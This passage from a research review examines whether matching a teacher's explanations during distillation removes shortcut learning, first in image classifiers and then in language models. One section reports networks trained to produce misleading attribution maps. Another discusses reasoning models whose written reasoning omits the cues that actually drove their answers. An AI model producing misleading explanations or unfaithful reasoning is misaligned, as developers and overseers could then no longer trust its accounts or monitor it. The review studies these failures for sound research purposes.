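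Bassi and colleagues also list results for methods that reduce shortcut learning by treating groups of examples differently. The best of these scored 58.2% on reversed Coloured MNIST and 31.9% on reversed COCO-on-Places, although 20% of their training images didn't have the shortcut. Distillation had the advantage of a clean teacher, which these methods lacked. Their figures come from an earlier study whose versions of the tasks had slightly different classes.

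On COCO-on-Places, they ran three methods that use masks to penalise attribution on the background. None exceeded 36% on the ordinary test, so these networks too had mostly failed to learn the task. One of the methods was ISNet, which applies the penalty to LRP maps. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (2024) had found ISNet far more effective. Its researchers added a triangle, circle or square to the background of X-rays, faces and dogs to indicate the class. Only ISNet and a pipeline that cuts out the foreground before classifying it were never influenced by the shapes. ISNet's 26% on COCO-on-Places therefore seems to reflect a failure of training in that setting, where Bassi and colleagues say the mask methods needed very high penalty weights and converged with difficulty.

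GALS, which trains on labels but guides the network with attention maps from a model such as CLIP, comes closer to the LRP student on DogsWithTies. It got 72 reversed dogs right, six fewer than the LRP student, and chance could again explain the difference.

### From planted to natural shortcuts

Every shortcut in these experiments is artificial, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The ordinary and reversed tests can therefore contain the same digits or dogs, so any fall in accuracy must come from the planted feature. Artificial shortcuts also make a clean teacher easy to obtain, since anyone who knows that colour is the shortcut can recolour the digits at random, and anyone with the object masks can replace the scenes with noise. Natural shortcuts, such as differences between hospitals' X-ray machines, may be spread over the whole image and may not be so simple to remove.

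In a later version of their work, Bassi and colleagues use more natural data. They compare their method with 14 others on five datasets, including Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays for distinguishing COVID-19 from pneumonia. As in COCO-on-Places, the teacher classifies images without their backgrounds, which a large segmentation model removes. They report that the student relied less on the shortcuts than models trained with the other methods, and generalised better to hospitals not in the training data.

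The hospital result is the most relevant to practice because no one planted the differences between hospitals. It is also harder to interpret than the reversed tests. Hospitals differ in their patients and diagnostic habits as well as in the marks on their images, so we can't tell from better accuracy at a new hospital which cue the student stopped using. Removing the background would also leave any cues inside the lungs' outline, such as the contrast produced by a particular machine.

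### Independent tests

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of e²KD's Waterbirds results or Bassi and colleagues' LRP results. The nearest test by others is the comparison of distillation methods on data with planted digits, which included neither method.

Studies that use human annotations in place of a teacher provide indirect evidence. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) argues, from analysis and experiments, that penalising a network when its explanations differ from human ones acts on one example at a time, and reduces the shortcut on other inputs only if the network is also made very smooth. It proposes instead treating the annotation as a list of features that may vary, and training the network to give the same answer when they do. An explanation-matching loss also compares maps only on the distillation images, so a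 low loss would not show that the student avoids the shortcut on new images. Bassi and colleagues' reversed tests offer some reassurance, because the LRP students kept their accuracy on combinations absent from their training data.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) provides a benchmark that could help compare the methods. It places clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10 and adds a shortcut that matches the label in 10%, 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, where 10% is chance level for ten classes. The target explanation is a mask of the clothing. If researchers replaced this mask with a clean teacher's map, they could measure how the value of explanation matching changes as conflict examples become rarer. Experiments so far cover only the extreme case of no conflict examples, while Waterbirds in its usual form and most natural datasets contain a few.

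## What must hold for explanation matching to remove a shortcut?

Explanation matching almost eliminated the colour shortcut in Bassi and colleagues' digit classifiers, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' bird classifiers trained with it still did worse than guessing on conflict examples. At least four conditions must hold for the method to work. The teacher must not rely on the shortcut, its explanation maps must distinguish the shortcut from the intended feature, the maps must reflect what a network computes, and the student must be able to match them.

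### The teacher must not rely on the shortcut

The two-feature example shows how free of the shortcut a teacher needs to be. Suppose the teacher gives the spurious feature s a weight of t and the intended feature x a weight of 2 − 3t. Since s = 3x throughout the distillation data, this teacher outputs 2 at x = +1 for any t. At x = +1 and s = −3, it outputs 2 − 6t. A student that starts from zero and matches only outputs always ends with a weight of 0.6 on s, while one that also matches gradients copies the teacher's weights. The table gives each student's output at x = +1 and s = −3, where the correct answer is positive.

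| Teacher's weight on s | Student matching outputs only | Student also matching gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | +2.0 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Matching gradients reduces the student's reliance on s whenever the teacher relies on it less than the student otherwise would. But the student classifies the conflict example correctly only if the teacher's weight on s is below 1/3. Matching a partly reliant teacher may therefore reduce the student's reliance on s and still leave it misclassifying that example. Similarly, on Waterbirds, matching maps improved the student, but it still repeated most of its partly reliant teacher's mistakes.

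Accuracy on ordinary data can't identify a clean teacher, because all the teachers in the table give the same answers on it. A developer needs a flip test, and even that can't rule out reliance on a feature nobody suspects.

#### Removing the feature from the teacher's input

Bassi and colleagues replaced backgrounds with noise so that the teacher couldn't use them, but this guarantees only that the teacher ignores the background. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* tested a similar classifier on chest X-rays, using one network to cut out the lungs and a second to classify them. On X-rays from sources not used in training, its macro-F1 for detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia was 0.645, compared with 0.546 for an ordinary network. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.576 and 0.566, a difference well within the margin of error.

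The researchers suggest that a classifier of cut-out images may base its decisions on the outline of the cut-out region. A student that matched such a teacher's explanation maps might learn to rely on the shape of the lungs. Other cues inside the lungs could also remain after the cutting.

#### Using a large pretrained model

Bassi and colleagues used CLIP as a teacher because it stays accurate on many datasets that differ from its training data, which suggests that it learned few shortcuts. They attribute this to the diversity of its training images. Training on captions does not protect a model if the images are biased, and fine-tuning CLIP on biased data makes it less robust. A developer who first adapts CLIP to the distillation data could therefore lose the robustness that made it a good teacher.

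This case for CLIP relies on studies from 2021 and 2022, and good accuracy across many datasets doesn't show that a model ignores a particular feature. The evidence on neckties and bow ties is direct, since CLIP was equally accurate whether the ties matched the dog's breed, were absent or were swapped. But the researchers had added the ties, so CLIP couldn't have learned earlier that mastiffs wear red ones. Natural correlations are a harder test. Most photographs of waterbirds show them on or near water, so a model trained on web photographs could have learned to use the water, and more such photographs wouldn't correct it. The dog experiment is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained teacher would be free of a natural shortcut.

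### The map must distinguish the two features

A map with one score per position can separate a bird from the water behind it, but it can't separate a digit's colour from its shape. Late-layer maps are especially unsuitable for digits because a standard ResNet reduces a 28 by 28 pixel digit to a single position in its last convolutional layer.

A small example shows what the sign of a score and separate colour channels add. Suppose an image has two positions, A and B, each with a red and a green value. The first class has ink at A and the second has ink at B. In the training data, ink at A is always red and ink at B is always green. A shape rule adds up the ink at A and subtracts the ink at B. A colour rule adds up the red ink and subtracts the green. Both output +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. For an image with red ink at A, their maps are:

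| Map | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each position (A, B) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input (red A, green A, red B, green B) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Input gradient without signs, same order | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Input gradient with signs, same order | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

Only the signed gradient distinguishes the rules, because adding green ink at A would raise the shape rule's output and lower the colour rule's. Gradient times input doesn't show this difference because the green value at A is zero, and neither does LRP with ε = 0 in a ReLU network.

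LRP nevertheless worked best on Coloured MNIST, probably because real digits share strokes. A shape rule gives little relevance to strokes that a 3 and an 8 share and negative relevance to strokes that suggest another digit, while a colour rule gives positive relevance to all ink of the right colour. LRP could work less well when a spurious feature, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray, scales the intended feature's contribution by the same factor at every pixel.

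#### Why one class is not enough

A network can also use a spurious feature to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Suppose a bird classifier computes these logits, where each term is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise:

waterbird logit = waterbird features − 2 · land

landbird logit = landbird features − 2 · water

For a waterbird on water, the waterbird logit is 1 and the landbird logit is −2. The contributions to the waterbird logit come entirely from the bird, so the map for the predicted class shows only the bird. The same is true of a landbird on land. But for a waterbird on land, the logits are −1 and 0, and the classifier predicts landbird. The background determines every prediction, even though it doesn't appear in the predicted-class map for any training image.

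Output matching doesn't rule out this solution, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, and a clean teacher could produce the same difference from the bird alone. The landbird map for a waterbird on water would reveal the problem as a negative score on the water. But Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so it wouldn't show this either.

For this reason, ISNet applies its background penalty to the maps for all classes, so its training slows as the number of classes grows. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues match maps only for the teacher's top class. A student could still use this solution under their method, although nobody has tested whether their Waterbirds students did. As a compromise, Bassi and colleagues choose the top class half the time and another class the other half. With two classes, this covers the losing class often, but with 1,000 classes,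 any particular losing class is chosen for a given image about once in 2,000 passes over the data.

### The map must reflect what the network computes

An explanation map that describes an ordinary network well may stop doing so once the network trains on the map. Bassi and colleagues call this failure spurious mapping. For example, a network's late-layer map may highlight the bird in an image while the network classifies the image by the water.

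The evidence comes from GAIN, a method that penalises Grad-CAM scores outside a mask. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* tested it on images of three dog breeds with planted shapes. GAIN's macro-F1 was 0.935 when the shapes matched the breeds and 0.100 when they pointed to the wrong breed, barely better than an ordinary network's 0.926 and 0.071. The researchers report that the background could influence GAIN's decisions even when its Grad-CAM maps showed no attention to it. GAIN helped more on a set of faces, where its score fell from 0.886 to 0.633, while the ordinary network's fell from 0.974 to 0.398.

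Spurious mapping does not always occur. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it did not occur with GAIN on Stanford Dogs, the larger dataset that the three breeds came from, although it had in the earlier experiments on COVID-19, tuberculosis and the three breeds. The same paper argues that spurious mapping can't affect LRP, because LRP traces relevance through every layer back to the input. That argument is sound, but LRP maps can mislead in other ways.

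#### Networks trained to produce misleading maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately trained networks to have misleading maps. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training with the loss

L = classification loss + λ · map loss

In one version, the map loss lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest. The researchers then used a fixed criterion to count how often the manipulation succeeded on 10,000 validation images. The table gives this success rate, followed by the manipulated network's accuracy, both in per cent.

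| Network | Original accuracy | Trained to change Grad-CAM | Trained to change LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 96.0, 72.1 | 96.3, 71.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 99.9, 74.7 | 61.5, 73.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 98.3, 73.1 | 53.8, 72.3 |

Heo and colleagues tested whether the manipulated networks had started to use different pixels, which would make their new maps accurate. Using the DenseNet-121 with altered Grad-CAM maps, they disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. When the order came from the original network's map, the original and manipulated networks lost confidence at almost the same rate, so the manipulated network was still using much the same pixels as before. When the order came from the manipulated network's map, the prediction weakened more slowly than with a random order, so the new map pointed to pixels that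 mattered less than random ones.

Another version was designed to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, an elephant and a fire engine. With LRP, the swap succeeded for about 95% of test images on VGG19, about a third on ResNet-50 and none on DenseNet-121, so some networks are much harder to manipulate than others. Grad-CAM also passes an earlier sanity check, which tests whether an explanation method's maps change when a network's weights or training labels are randomised. Passing that check therefore doesn't protect a method from this kind of training.

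Heo and colleagues' loss has the same form as the e²KD loss, with a term for the answers and a weighted term for the maps. But their target maps were misleading by design, whereas a student can match a clean teacher's maps by actually using the teacher's features. Their networks were also fully trained at the start, so changing the maps may have been easier than learning new features. This suggests that explanation matching is riskier when it is used late to repair a student that already relies on a shortcut than when it is part of training from the start, though no one has compared the two.

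The results also don't transfer exactly to Bassi and colleagues' method. Heo and colleagues mostly manipulated LRP maps at a late layer, where they found manipulation easier, and used a different LRP rule for the convolutional layers. But maps traced all the way to the input also changed, so tracing relevance that far doesn't guarantee an accurate map.

#### A map describes small changes

Even exact matching on every distillation image may not be enough. Consider a student that computes

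f(x, s) = 2x + 2 · sign(s) − 2 · sign(x)

where sign is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. In the distillation data x and s always have the same sign, so the last two terms cancel and the student outputs 2x, like the clean teacher. Its gradient is also the teacher's, (2, 0), because a small change in x or s doesn't change either sign. Gradient times input gives the same scores for both models too. But at x = +1 and s = −3, the student outputs −2, which is the wrong class.

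Gradient descent is unlikely to find this exact function, but an image network that treats the background as either water or land, with nothing in between, could behave similarly. Changing a few pixels of a lake would not alter its answer, but replacing the lake with a forest would. This illustrates the concern in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that constraining explanation maps affects a network's behavior on other inputs only if the network is smooth.

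Averaging the map over many noisy copies of an image makes it harder to fake. When Heo and colleagues tried to manipulate such averaged gradient maps on VGG19, the network lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among its five best guesses), compared with about one point for the other manipulations. An explanation-matching loss could use averaged maps, but this would require computing several maps per image, and the maps would still describe only the effects of small changes to the image.

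The best reply to these worries is that Bassi and colleagues' LRP students were accurate on images with reversed colours and scenes, which they could not have achieved merely by producing the right maps. Their Grad-CAM student failed on reversed scenes, as we would expect from spurious mapping. Accuracy on changed images is the better evidence in both cases, because a student's maps are poor evidence of what it uses once it has been trained to produce them.

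### The student must be able to match the map

A student may be too small to compute the intended feature, or it may be able to compute the feature but learn it slowly. Hermann and colleagues made features harder to extract by passing them through random nonlinear layers before mixing them into the input. Networks relied more on the shortcut when the intended feature was harder to extract than the shortcut. The map loss has to overcome this bias as well as transfer the teacher's knowledge.

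Abbasi's small students relied on a planted feature more than their larger teacher did, but there is little evidence of how small a student can be before explanation matching fails. In Bassi and colleagues' experiment on scenes, the student was as large as its teacher. In their experiment on dogs, the student was smaller than CLIP and much less accurate, but the small dataset could explain the lower accuracy as easily as the student's size.

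Explanation matching may be easier for a small student than feature distillation. CLIP's internal features represent many concepts unrelated to dogs, whereas its explanation for one breed covers only what matters for that breed. Bassi and colleagues offer this as one reason feature distillation failed completely in that experiment.

The map loss can also reveal a problem that the output loss misses. In the two-feature example, a student that can use only s has zero output loss with the weights (0, 2/3). But the squared difference between its gradient and the teacher's is 2² + (2/3)², or about 4.4, and can't fall to zero. A map loss that stays high is therefore a sign that the student has not copied its teacher, although a low one doesn't prove that it has. To judge what counts as high, a developer could train the same student on data without the shortcut and see how low its map loss gets.

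#### Noisy maps

A high map loss can also come from noise. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* compared LRP with gradient times input as ways of penalising attention to the background. On the dogs, with VGG19, both versions resisted misleading shapes almost equally well, with macro-F1 scores of 0.548 and 0.545. With the deeper DenseNet-121, LRP scored 0.807 on faces and 0.775 on X-rays, while gradient times input scored 0.503 and 0.417.

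The gradient version's score hardly changed when the shapes on faces became misleading, so it ignored them, but it had learned the task badly. The comparison doesn't isolate depth because the datasets differ as well as the networks, but it is consistent with Bassi and colleagues' failure to train a DenseNet-121 on gradient maps. A developer with a deep student should probably start with LRP and check the student's ordinary accuracy before testing whether it avoids the shortcut.

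#### Choosing the weight of the map loss

Developers who train a student on both outputs and maps have to choose how to balance the two, and ordinary validation data can lead them to the wrong choice. On tuberculosis X-rays from the same sources as the training data, ISNet had a lower macro-F1 than the ordinary network (0.974 versus more than 0.985), but on X-rays from another source it scored higher (0.738 versus 0.566).

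Parchami-Araghi and colleagues relied on shifted validation images, while Bassi and colleagues avoided needing them by either removing the output loss or confining it to the last layer. When they confined it, they weighted the loss so that it started between about 0.1 and 10. If several settings did equally well on ordinary validation images, they preferred the one that worked for most of the methods they compared.

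A developer who does have shifted images can use them for validation or for training. If a clean teacher can label them, they are conflict examples, and adding them to the distillation data may remove the shortcut without any maps. Explanation matching has the clearest advantage when there are too few such images to train on.

### How to test whether it worked

A practitioner needs a test set with the correlation reversed, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The first use of this set is to test the teacher, since a teacher that fails it can't be expected to produce a student that passes. The next step is to train four students with the same architecture, starting weights, distillation data and number of passes:

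1. one trained on labels without a teacher
2. one trained on the clean teacher's outputs
3. one trained on the clean teacher's outputs and maps
4. one trained on the outputs and maps of a deliberately shortcut-reliant teacher

Ordinary training on the biased data will usually produce the shortcut-reliant teacher, and the flip test can confirm that it relies on the feature. This teacher should have the same architecture as the clean teacher and match its accuracy and confidence on ordinary images as closely as possible. If the method trains on maps alone, the third and fourth students should too.

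| Result on the reversed test | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Student 2 does much better than student 1 | The clean teacher's outputs already remove part of the shortcut |
| Student 3 does much better than student 2 | Matching maps adds something to matching outputs |
| Student 3 does much better than student 4 | The benefit depends on what the teacher relies on |
| Students 3 and 4 both do well | The map loss probably acts as a general constraint, for instance by making the network smoother |
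| Students 3 and 4 both do badly | The maps miss the shortcut, or the student can't match them |

Neither of the two main studies of explanation matching against shortcuts compares students 3 and 4. Adding a student trained only on the shortcut-reliant teacher's outputs would also show how much of student 4's behaviour came from the maps.

The reversed images used for the final test must play no part in choosing settings, and there must be enough of them to tell two students apart. At an accuracy of about 77%, it takes roughly 570 images for a 5-point difference between students to be twice its standard error, if the two results are treated as independent. Bassi and colleagues' dog test had 101 images. The practitioner should also train each student several times with different random seeds.

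## Does explanation matching carry over to language models?

Researchers have trained language models to match a teacher's attributions and to imitate its written reasoning, and both methods can raise accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether matching a teacher's attributions stops a language model from using a known shortcut. The evidence that such matching prevents shortcut use comes from image models.

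### A shortcut in text

In natural language inference, the task in MNLI, models tend to treat word overlap as a sign that the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). The shortcut is to count the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise and answer "entailed" when the share is high:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap | Shortcut's answer | Correct answer |
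|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple play in the tide with their young son. | A couple play with their son. | 6 of 6 | Entailed | Entailed |
| A couple play in the tide with their young son. | The family is sitting down for dinner. | 1 of 7 | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| The couple near the boy played in the tide. | The boy played in the tide. | 6 of 6 | Entailed | Not entailed |

The third pair is a conflict example. All six words of its hypothesis appear in the premise in the same order, but it was the couple who played.

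Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, measured how strongly individual features are associated with the labels in SNLI, a training set of about 550,000 sentence pairs. The strongest association they list is between the entailment label and an overlap of at least 80% between the two sentences in a pair, with a z-statistic of 140. The next strongest is between the neutral label and the word "for", with a z-statistic of 94.

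They also used HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built from pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Half the pairs are entailed, so a model that relied only on this overlap would score 50%. BART-large, a language model that Ross, Peters and Marasović trained on 1,000 SNLI pairs, scored 84.6% on SNLI's own test set and 50.2% on HANS. Distillation doesn't obviously help with examples like these, since Cheng and colleagues' distilled students did about as well on them as students trained without a teacher.

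### Matching attributions between BERT models

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, brought attribution matching to BERT. Their attribution method, integrated gradients, compares the input with an empty baseline, here a row of padding symbols. It moves from the baseline to the input in m steps and averages the gradient along the way. For one number e in a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word), with baseline value e′, the score is

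IG = (e − e′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂e, with the gradient taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1 to m

F is the probability of the class being explained. The researchers set m, the number of steps, to 1 in their main experiments because more steps would require too much computation. With one step, the method uses only the gradient at the input and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the padding baseline.

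The next step combines the scores within each word's embedding into one score per word by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the teacher, the method first drops the embedding dimensions with the lowest scores. It then scales each map to length 1 and joins the maps for all classes into one list, A. The student's loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL + β · ‖A_teacher − A_student‖

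CE is the usual term for matching the labels, and KL is the usual term for matching the teacher's outputs. Using all the classes helps because a map for the predicted class alone can fail to show a shortcut. But squaring discards the signs, so the teacher and student could have the same map even if "near" lowers the teacher's score for entailment and raises the student's.

The teacher was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the student was a six-layer BERT with 66 million. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI. The researchers submitted their best model to the official server to get the test scores.

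| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Student, labels alone | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Student, output distillation | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| Student, AD-KD | 83.4 | 79.6 |

More than half of the 1.0-point test gain over output distillation came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On MNLI's main test, the gain was 0.4 points. Training took 1.2 to 3 times as long as output distillation.

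Wu, Chen and colleagues also found that the student's maps moved closer to the teacher's on both the training data and the development data, so the student hadn't merely memorised the maps. But the development data contain the same correlations as the training data, and the researchers did not use HANS or any other test designed to make a shortcut fail. Their only additional task was MultiRC, which tests comprehension of longer passages. The student scored 68.7% on it, compared with 67.7% for output distillation.

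Word-level maps may also be poorly suited to this shortcut, because overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a property of any one word. On the first pair in the table, a model that understands the sentences and one that counts shared words could both give high scores to "couple", "play" and "son". Their maps should differ more on the third pair, where only the model that understands the sentences has to use "near". But such pairs are rare in the training data, which is why the shortcut works there.

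### Later work on attributions

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation* (2024) converts the teacher's attribution scores into rationales for a small T5 model. It reports better performance on four datasets covering language inference, commonsense questions and arithmetic, though the student remained far behind its teacher. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) uses a teacher's attribution maps to guide a translation student's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. In some cases this brought the student's translations 20 to 30 points closer to the teacher's on BLEU, a 100-point scale of word overlap. Attention-based maps helped most, and gradient times input ranked near the bottom. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) also found attention the most effective explanation for helping a student predict its teacher's answers.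 These experiments measure how well a student performs or imitates its teacher, and a student can do both by using a shortcut.

The closest successor in aim is LeaF, a method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, designed to remove spurious correlations. It uses gradients to find misleading words but doesn't train the student to match them:

1. Select training problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong.
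2. Compute how sensitive each model is to each token (a word or part of a word), and rescale the scores so that the two models are comparable.
3. Mark tokens to which the student is sensitive and the teacher is not, if both models answer correctly without them.
4. Delete the marked passages one at a time, and train the student to match the teacher's outputs on both the original and the shortened problems.

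The full method raised average scores over ordinary distillation by 1.7 to 2.9 points in mathematics and 2.1 to 2.6 points in programming, with teachers of about 70 billion parameters and students of 1 to 3 billion. Deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered accuracy on two of the three mathematics tests, so the choice of tokens matters.

Shortening a problem while keeping the teacher's answer is similar to adding conflict examples, because it separates the misleading words from the rest of the problem. But LeaF's first step skips examples the student gets right, which limits the shortcuts it can find. If a cue agrees with the label in every training example, a student that relies on it gets those examples right, so LeaF never examines them. Guo and colleagues tested only on ordinary benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the deleted passages included any stable shortcut.

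*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) addresses shortcuts directly, but it relies on varied examples rather than a teacher's explanations. The method groups problems that have the same logical structure but different subject matter, and suppresses weight updates that conflict between problems in a group. The paper reports up to 14.3 points higher accuracy than other methods on data unlike the training data.

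### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation of language models, the student often trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student writes its own text, an early mistake can lead it into situations that the training text never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score every token of an answer that the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes this method as a core technique for training language models after their initial training on large amounts of text.

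For the token yₜ that the student wrote at position t, after the prompt x and the earlier tokens, the score is

Aₜ = log(student's probability of yₜ) − log(teacher's probability of yₜ)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, A is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher 0.4, A is −1.4, and training makes it more likely.

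This gives the student detailed feedback on its own reasoning, which could help when the student writes the shortcut out. If it writes "every word appears in the premise, so it follows", a teacher that doesn't use the shortcut may give that step a low probability. But the prompts come from a fixed dataset. If word overlap predicts the label in all of them, the student can still use overlap to get the right answers without writing that down.

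The teacher's scores can also be wrong. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared them with an automatic check of the final answers, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters and teachers with 4 to 235 billion. The scores sometimes favoured a wrong answer or penalised a right one. One concern is that the teacher has to score text it would not have written itself.

#### Signals that ignore the input

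In *When Teachers Mislead*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study a different fault, which they call spurious signals. These are large scores that hardly depend on the question. For example, a teacher may favour a stock phrase whatever the problem is, or penalise a valid step for its style.

To find them, the method scores the student's answer a second time with the prompt removed. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the teacher's feedback depends on the input:

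Δₜ = |Aₜ with the prompt − Aₜ without it|

Suppose a token has a score of 2.3 with the prompt. If its score without the prompt is 2.2, Δ is 0.1 and the feedback probably reflects a general habit. If its score without the prompt is 0.3, Δ is 2.0 and the feedback depends on the prompt. The method drops tokens with both a small Δ and a large score, starting with the overlap between the lowest 20% by Δ and the highest 30% by size of score. In the visual-understanding experiments, it adjusts these shares during training to avoid discarding too much feedback.

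The table gives average scores. The mathematics student had 1.7 billion parameters and its teacher had 4 billion. For the two visual tasks, the student had 2 billion and the teacher had 35 billion.

| Tasks | Student before | On-policy distillation | With the filter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 28.5 | 30.4 | 62.4 |
| Visual understanding | 46.5 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 70.0 |
| Visual reasoning | 55.2 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 75.6 |

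The filter added 2.6 to 7.5% to training time. On a geometry test, it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.2%. Dropping a similar number of random tokens gave 67.6%, so the gain depended on which tokens the filter dropped. The filter's margin over the best competing method was smaller, at 1.1 points in mathematics, and the published tables don't include variation between training runs.

The researchers say that students inherit these habits from their teachers, but their theory doesn't show this. It treats feedback that doesn't depend on the input as noise that averages to zero, and shows that this noise makes the student's weights drift. A consistent preference for a stock phrase would not average to zero but would push the student in the same direction each time, which is probably how a habit would pass on.

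These signals are also nearly the opposite of the shortcuts described for images and word overlap, which depend on the input but on the wrong part of it. If a teacher judges entailment by word overlap, removing the prompt removes both sentences and usually changes the teacher's scores a lot, so the filter would treat the feedback as well grounded and keep it. If the student had already copied both sentences into its answer, Δ would shrink whether the teacher relied on overlap or on valid reasoning.

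Removing only part of the prompt might work better. In SNLI, the word "nobody" is associated with the contradiction label, so a model can sometimes guess the label from the hypothesis alone. If removing only the premise leaves a teacher's score unchanged, the teacher probably relies on such a cue. Jiang and colleagues did not try this, and it would not detect reliance on word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, since that shortcut needs both sentences.

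*Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) comes closer to explanation matching because it trains the student to match the teacher's attention during on-policy distillation. But attention is an imperfect explanation. Wu, Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network's attention weights can change while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train students on that text. This can reasonably be called explanation matching. For the boy in the tide, a teacher might write, "The couple played. The boy was only near them, so nothing shows that he played." This explanation identifies which words matter and how, including the relation between them, which a list of word scores can't express. Written reasoning also requires no access to the teacher's weights, and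 Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest it as a substitute for attributions when the weights are unavailable.

The main objection is that an attribution map is computed from the network's weights and activations, while written reasoning is another output. A teacher can decide by overlap and then write a sensible argument about couples and boys. A student trained on this text learns to write such arguments, but it may also learn to decide by overlap. The text may even hide the problem from a developer who reads it.

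#### Do models mention the cues they use?

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that favours one option. They select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer to the suggested option, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

A comparison of three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, found them substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also cites work showing that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, and that this varies sharply between families of models. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether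 the answer changed, and found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written reasoning may influence the model's computation without fully describing it. It also warns against searching for the hint's wording, because a model may mention a hint in a final check even when the hint played no part in its reasoning.

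This is a fair criticism of hint tests as a general measure of faithfulness, but it matters less for distillation. To stop a student from learning a shortcut, the text has to distinguish the shortcut from the intended reasoning, and leaving out the cue that decided the answer removes that information. Hints also differ from shortcuts learned in training. A model can quote a hint, but relying on overlap is a statistical habit that may be much harder to put into words, so a model that reliably reports hints might still never mention overlap.

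#### What students learn from explanations

Students trained on a teacher's reasoning may not use it, even when it is good. *SCOTT* (2023) reports that they can learn to answer from correlations between questions and answers, while still writing out the reasoning. To prevent this, it trains the student on altered reasoning that leads to a different answer, so that the student has to follow the text. This made students rely more on their reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning itself is free of shortcuts.

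Ross, Peters and Marasović directly tested how training on human-written explanations affects models' use of shortcuts. They trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, some to give only a label and others to give a label followed by an explanation. With little training data, explanations often made BART and GPT-2 models more robust on language inference. With more data, explanations tended to make models less robust, although larger models in the same family usually did better. Explanations made T5 models worse on HANS at every amount of data.

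The researchers also shuffled the explanations among the training examples so that they no longer matched. The table gives results for BART-large trained on 1,000 pairs. The hard test contains SNLI pairs on which known spurious features point to the wrong label. The last two rows give changes in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Training | SNLI test | Hard SNLI test | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
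| Labels alone | 84.6 | 73.8 | 50.2 |
| With explanations | +1.1 ± 0.2 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | +0.4 ± 0.2 |
| With shuffled explanations | −0.6 ± 0.4 | −2.5 ± 1.6 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |

The content of the explanations mattered on the two SNLI tests. On HANS, which tests word overlap most directly, correct explanations helped by less than half a point, and shuffled ones did at least as well. These explanations did not stop the model from relying on overlap.

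The type of explanation mattered too. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. Attribution matching had suggested that information about the wrong answers helps, since matching maps for all classes worked better than matching a map for one.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted cues that correlated with the labels in the training data, then removed the correlation at test time. Explanations may counteract planted cues more easily than word overlap, which is tied to the meaning of the sentences. Neither study used a teacher model's explanations. In the experiments by Ross, Peters and Marasović, the explanation came after the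 label, so the model could choose its answer without using the explanation. Models that reason before answering might benefit more.

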